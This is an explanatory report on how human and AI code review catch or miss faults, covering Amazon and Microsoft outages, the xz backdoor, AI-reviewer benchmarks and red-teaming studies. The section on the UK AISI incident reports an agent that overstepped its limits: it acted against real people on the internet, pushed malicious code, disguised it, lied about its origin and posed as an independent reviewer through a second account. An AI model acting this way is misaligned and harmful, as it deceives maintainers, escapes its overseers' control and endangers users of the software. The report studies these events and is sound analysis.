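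According to the *Financial Times*, a briefing note for a meeting on Amazon's outages described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the business. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also listed new uses of generative AI, for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of one document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

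According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. This rule added to the ordinary code review Amazon already had. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

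Amazon disputes most of this.

| | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern of incidents | One incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| New approvals | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |
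| The meeting | A "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |

The two accounts of AI's role may both be accurate. In the incident that involved AI, Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Someone could reasonably call the result an AI-assisted change even if a person typed every line. The accounts of the approval rule are harder to reconcile. Amazon may have discussed the rule without adopting it, or applied it only in some teams, but Amazon denies the rule, so it isn't an established fact.

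If Amazon's explanation is right, the engineer was the first person who could have caught the error, by checking the advice against a newer source. A colleague reviewing the change would have seen what the engineer did, but not necessarily that the idea came from an old wiki page. The best argument for involving a senior engineer is that they are more likely to know the page is out of date. Seniority alone may not help much with other kinds of fault, since years of experience made no detectable difference in the experiments by Braz's team.

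Senior engineers also have limited time. Suppose one of them reviews changes from five junior colleagues, each of whom submits four AI-assisted changes a day. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes a day. A senior engineer with other duties would have to read faster or approve some changes unread.

The reports came out within days of the outages, too early to show whether extra approvals prevented anything. Later evidence is more about the cause of outages than the approval rule. Woodruff argued in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (November 2026) that developers can no longer properly review all the code that AI produces. He conceded that his critics could fairly say nobody had linked a single outage to AI-written code, and he cited Amazon's correction. He describes the danger as emerging.

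### The maintainer who refused malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, usually on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to find out the most the models could do.

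In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that were directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and pressed its maintainer to accept it, partly through people it had invented. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

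AISI's summary says that a human maintainer caught the code, and separately mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and examined it safely. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the problem first and warned the maintainer in the public discussion. The maintainer then confirmed the danger and closed the pull request.

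The agent responded by changing its code to look harmless, claiming that the dangerous part was left over from private testing, and repeatedly insisting that the maintainer merge the change. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the code. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters that the replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion.

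The invented reviewer's approval came from the code's own author, which is a reason to be careful about counting approvals. A maintainer who saw one stranger object and another approve might have thought the reviewers were evenly split.

Demir was suspicious and settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment, with Anthropic's Claude helping him evaluate it. A reviewer who only read the discussion would have had less protection against the pressure.

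Demir had no duty to look at the pull request, and whether someone like him reads a given change is largely luck, particularly in a small project. The maintainer was responsible for the project and might have refused the code without a warning, but nobody can know that. One refusal is also weak evidence about maintainers in general, because even if one in five would give in, a single attempt would still fail 80% of the time.

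AISI's staff were a second human check, and they noticed the problem later than they could have. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, a security tool detected unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked, and such monitoring could have stopped them sooner.

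The incident was possible because AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with older models. It says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The testers had also given some agents the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible to solve as intended, but some agents with the right instructions misbehaved too. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It concludes that in several cases, only human vigilance stopped an agent's attempt from succeeding.

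### The xz backdoor and the Microsoft 365 outage

Similar pressure worked on the only maintainer of xz, a compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for more than two years. Meanwhile, other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow, and he eventually shared control with Jia Tan. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that run it. Anyone could have inspected xz, but part of the malicious code was absent from the public repository where reviewers would normally look. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later while measuring the performance of other software, when he investigated why remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He reported it to a public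 security mailing list on 29 March, and Linux distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions, before the backdoor had reached most of their stable releases.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 began with a hidden Windows defect that the company had accidentally introduced in July. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect made the servers that connect users to its email service stop responding under heavy load. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the change passed its load tests because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the fault got worse with more cores. On 12 November, three normal conditions coincided: some servers were out of service for maintenance, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the remaining ones, and North America was at its busiest. At the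 worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers stopped responding. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and disrupted hospitals and courts as well as businesses.

Everyone could see that email had failed, but Microsoft took about three hours to establish that it was dealing with missing servers and not a surge in traffic, and 15 hours to begin reversing the July change. These times come from the final report, as covered in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. Internal memos described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* may explain the delay. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and one executive called the response a "fog of war". With that many people involved, someone may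 have the right explanation without the others learning of it.

Microsoft says that AI tools didn't cause the outage. Woodruff describes the July change as human-written code that competent people had properly reviewed, but this is his inference, because Microsoft's statement doesn't show who read the code or how carefully. Even a careful reading might not have helped much, because the fault appeared only with a certain combination of hardware and traffic. Testing on the newest servers under realistic load would have been more likely to expose it.

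The people in charge of GPT-4o, xz and Microsoft 365 took between one and two days to contain each problem once they knew that something was seriously wrong. The time before they knew varied far more, from three days for GPT-4o to over three months for the Microsoft defect. Quicker decisions by managers would have made no difference while a fault had no visible effect, as was the case with Microsoft's before November.

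### Why published incidents give a distorted picture

The public is more likely to hear about a problem that reviewers missed than one they caught. People notice an outage when their email stops working, but when a code reviewer rejects a dangerous change, the only trace may be a closed pull request. Suppose that reviewers at many companies see 1,000 dangerous changes and stop 900 of them. If the public learns about one in 300 of the catches and one in ten of the misses, it will read about three catches and ten misses. Judging by those reports, the reviewers would seem to have caught 23% of the problems, when they had caught 90%.

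The rejection of the malicious code could easily have gone unpublished. Anyone reading the discussion would have seen a student and a maintainer reject a suspicious contribution from a stranger. The case became known as an AI incident only because AISI's own security tool raised an alarm and the institute decided to publish what it found. Its announcement on 4 August did not name the student or the project.

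Journalists and companies also treat an outage differently when AI may have caused it. Before the dispute over its shopping website, Amazon contested a *Financial Times* report that its AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* calls that rebuttal unusual. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the cloud division, notes that Amazon published two such rebuttals in three weeks but had never, as far as its author remembers, demanded a correction to coverage of a routine outage. Readers therefore see more claims and denials about AI than about ordinary mistakes, but they can't use this coverage to judge how often each occurs.

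Databases of AI incidents can repeat disputed claims from the press. The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. Its entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) draws on a press report and attributes outages in Amazon's shop and at AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that AI wrote any of the code behind the shop's outages, and says that AWS wasn't involved in them. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. A researcher who counted such entries would still record this one as a failure of human review.

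Organisations also leave out failures that seemed too small to investigate. According to the Microsoft memos, an executive said the component behind the November outage had had roughly ten years of "acceptable failures". Some of those may have been warnings, but without an account of them, outsiders can't tell whether engineers missed the warnings or noticed them and accepted the risk.

Other misses are not listed here because nobody knows about them. If traffic had been lighter on 12 November, Microsoft's defect might still be in use, and the company's records would count the July change as a success. Undiscovered misses make checkers look better than they are, but unreported catches have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger. AISI is now searching its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that its staff may have overlooked.

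## How human checks compare and combine with automated ones

The student who caught the malicious code in AISI's exercise became suspicious first and then had an AI model help him evaluate it. Many software projects now reverse this order, with an AI reviewer commenting on a pull request before a person decides whether to merge it. Whether this helps depends on how many faults the AI catches that the person would have missed and how much time the person loses to the AI's mistakes.

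### How an AI code reviewer works

The simplest AI code reviewer is a language model told to look for bugs. It receives a pull request's title, description and changed lines, and returns a list of comments, each with a line number, an explanation and a severity level. A more elaborate version gives the model its own first review and asks it to find what it missed. Some AI reviewers can also open the rest of the code and run tests, and some end with a verdict to accept or reject the change.

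In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) score AI code reviewers against real defects. They started with a public collection of 2,294 problem reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that fixed it. They traced the lines repaired by each fix back to the pull request that had introduced them. An AI reviewer reads that earlier pull request and counts as detecting the defect if at least one of its comments identifies the problem later reported.

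The researchers left out problems that more careful review probably couldn't have prevented and those they couldn't trace to a single pull request, which left 584 cases. They ran the reviewers on 174 of these, from a part of the collection that people had validated. The two best systems, which both used OpenAI models and the second look, detected about 33% of the known defects. Among defects labelled as highly severe, they detected 46% and 49%.

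These figures can't be compared with a human catch rate, because all 174 defects got into the software. Anyone who reviewed the original pull requests had either missed them or let them pass. The figures do suggest that AI reviewers can flag some faults that people let through. The models may have been trained on the public bug reports and fixes, which would make the scores too high. On the other hand, the two best systems couldn't run code, and stronger models have since appeared.

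### Useful comments and missed defects

Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial code reviewer from Google. Its comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

The 78% is a share of comments, and the 8% is a share of defects. Suppose a tool reviews 100 pull requests, each with one known defect, and writes two comments on each. If 78% of the comments are useful, developers get 156 useful comments and 44 useless ones. If the tool detects 8% of the defects, it misses 92. A developer who reads the comments will notice the 44 useless ones but not the 92 missed defects, so the tool may seem much better at finding defects than it is.

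A comment counted as useful if it identified the known defect or made any other valid point, such as a suggestion about style. A tool could therefore score 100% for usefulness by making only safe, obvious comments. Some of the other valid points may have been real faults that the benchmark hadn't labelled, so 8.1% isn't the tool's catch rate for all faults. The AI judges that classified the comments differed in how readily they called one useful. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms on sound code, because every pull request in it contained a defect.

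### Wrong code that passes the tests

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers that could open the project's code and write and run their own tests. The researchers used three Claude models from Anthropic, each at three settings for how much work it does before answering. Each model reviewed the same 90 AI-written changes at every setting, for 810 reviews in all. Of the 90 changes, 55 counted as wrong although they had passed the benchmark's original tests.

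| Model and effort setting | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes. By the researchers' count, about one in six AI-written changes to this project that pass the original tests is wrong. If Opus at high effort screened such changes, 91% of those it accepted would be correct, up from 83% without screening.

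Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written feedback described the defect. AI models identified these 111 by comparing the feedback with the defects, and no person checked the results. A person who read the feedback could have stopped some of these changes, while a system that acts only on the verdict would merge them. Many of the 290 acceptances may have been reasonable, because the stricter tests may have required more than the original requests did.

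### When a second model rewrites the code

An AI reviewer that can edit code may also break it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, write programs for 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. The table combines the published pass rates with the numbers of programs that reviewers repaired or broke.

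| Writer and reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

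Codex broke more than four times as many of Claude's programs as it repaired. In one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Part of the reason is that most of Claude's drafts were already correct. With 106 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, a reviewer that breaks one correct program in ten does more harm than good even if it repairs every wrong one.

No combination beat Claude working alone. Xiang and colleagues note that a reviewer that first decided whether to intervene might do less damage, but they didn't test one. Short contest problems are also unlike changes to a large piece of software, and some repairs had little to do with logic. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the scoring program from reading the code.

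### People working with an AI critic

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tested a milder arrangement in which the AI suggests criticisms and a person edits them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors from the same pool reviewed them. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. Even so, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

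Contractors working with a critic started with its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but less often added new ones. These pairs caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer invented ones, and they wrote more complete reviews than contractors working without help.

OpenAI's choice of bugs may have affected the comparison. It asked the contractors to insert bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the task harder for the AI. But CriticGPT had also trained on bugs of this kind. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' low catch rate mostly to making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They also warn that when an AI reports bugs that don't exist, it can mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

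The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, which suggests that critics could help raters as well as code reviewers. However, these critics were GPT-4-generation models. If newer ones report fewer nonexistent bugs, people will have fewer to remove, and adding a person could help less than it did in 2024.

### Copilot's reviewer and maintainers' workload

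Contractors in an experiment review a fixed number of programs, but in open source an automated reviewer may change how much people submit. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using the tool with 1,902 who didn't. The study measured changes in each group's monthly activity, so that lasting differences between the groups wouldn't distort the result.

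After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than expected from the comparison group. Each pull request also had about 14% more review comments, a count that may include Copilot's own. People submitted more pull requests at first, but their submissions later fell below those in the comparison group. Submissions from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were simple programs that propose routine updates, not AI agents.

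Pull requests from people were merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but those from bots took longer. The speedup was smaller for larger changes. As automated review spread at the customer-support company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of the code, but these open-source maintainers had more to review.

Maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more submissions. Xu and colleagues didn't measure defects, so their study can't show whether the extra work improved the software. A faster merge could mean that Copilot had answered the easy questions or that the maintainer had read the code less carefully.

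### What people and AI find in the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how far human and AI findings overlap in scientific peer review. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could make up to five points about each paper.

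About 26% of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those points correct. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that people had made. For 83% of those human points, they commented on the same part of the paper, but often with a different objection. The limit of five points probably explains some of the gap, because a typical human review made seven.

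The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' points correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. However, the AI reviewers' correct points were more often important than the best human's. The AI reviewers' recurring weaknesses included a poor grasp of the methods of particular subfields and exaggeration of minor problems.

The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did. The researchers compared each point from one reviewer with each point from another, and found that 21% of the pairs made the same criticism when both reviewers were AI, compared with 3% when both were human. Two identical lists of five points would normally score only 20%, because each point matches one of the five on the other list. The AI reviewers therefore often produced nearly the same list, unless single points frequently matched several others. The human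 score is low partly because their lists were longer, but on average one human reviewer still raised only about a quarter of another's points.

These results suggest that adding an AI reviewer to a human panel brings in new points, and that a second AI adds fewer. They don't include a catch rate, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the papers. They also come from reviews of scientific papers, and people and AI may find more of the same problems when they look for bugs in a short piece of code.

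### Human and automated red teaming

Testers can also automate some of their work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,674 people's attempts at 30 security challenges on a platform run by Dreadnode, the authors' employer. Participants could type messages by hand or write programs to send them. The success rates below count each participant's work on one challenge as a single case.

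| Approach | Challenges solved |
|---|---:|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 76.9% |
| Automation and work by hand | 63.1% |

Manual work was often faster when it succeeded, especially on challenges that called for a creative idea. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people develop the strategy and programs carry it out. In their data, however, participants who combined manual and automated work solved fewer challenges than those who only automated. Some participants may have turned to automation after failing by hand, in which case the combined group faced harder problems.

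Participants chose their own method, so the more skilled ones may have automated more. The researchers had to infer the method from the records. They labelled sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so many people who gave up quickly will have counted as manual failures. Each challenge had a fixed goal and an automatic check for success, so the figures measure how well people reach a known target. A company also wants its testers to discover failures that nobody has thought of.

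Automated attackers can be poor at finding new problems because they tend to repeat whatever works. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did this too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier automated methods usually produced either varied attacks or successful ones, but not both. To get both, they had one model generate many different goals and rewarded the attacking model for attacks unlike its previous ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate.

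### Shared blind spots

Language models learn from much of the same public text and code, so a model that reviews AI-written code may miss the errors that the writing model made. For example, if both misread an ambiguous request the same way, the reviewer will approve code that does the wrong thing.

The results from Shen and colleagues show that adding a second model helps less when both models miss the same problems. At medium effort, Opus rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been independent, at least one of them would have rejected about 42 of the changes. Together they rejected 34, only five more than Opus alone. Both models come from the same company, so models from different companies might overlap less. Some of the overlap may also be agreement that a disputed change was acceptable.

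Remembered fixes may be one source of these blind spots. The researchers asked Opus to write the official fix for each problem from the problem report alone. It reproduced about two-thirds of the changed lines that weren't in the report, which suggests that it had learned many of these fixes in training. When reviewing at medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong changes for problems whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 27% where it remembered only part of the fix. It may have compared the change with the remembered fix instead of checking what the code did. If the model that wrote the change remembers the same fix, its faulty version may look right to the reviewer. Another possible explanation is that problems with well-remembered fixes are harder to review.

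A model can catch some errors in code written by a model with the same training. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong programs when it reread them. Claude repaired 26 of the 33, but it was also the stronger programmer, so the experiment can't show whether a different model helps because it misses different errors or because it is more capable.

A person may notice errors that both models miss, especially if they know what the request was meant to achieve. How often this happens with AI-written code is unknown, because no people reviewed the changes in these two experiments.

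### Which combinations have measured gains

The best evidence for combining people with AI is the CriticGPT experiment, in which contractors working with the AI critics caught bugs at the same rate as the critics alone and reported fewer invented ones. Having one model review another's programs also produced a large gain, but only when the first model's drafts were often wrong. Adding a human decision to the classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands would have raised that share by less than one percentage point.

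Other combinations are still proposals. Pereira and colleagues recommend AI review as an aid to human reviewers, but they tested only the AI. The paper reviews suggest that a mixed panel would raise more valid points, but the researchers inferred this from separate reviews and didn't test whether such a panel leads to better papers. Mulla and colleagues recommend a division of labour for red teaming, but it hasn't been compared with full automation among testers of equal skill.

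A direct test of AI-assisted code review would give reviewers the same faulty and sound changes with and without an AI's comments, then count both the faults they catch and the sound changes they reject. It would also have to limit reviewers to the time they have at work, because OpenAI's contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on one program and few reviewers can do that.
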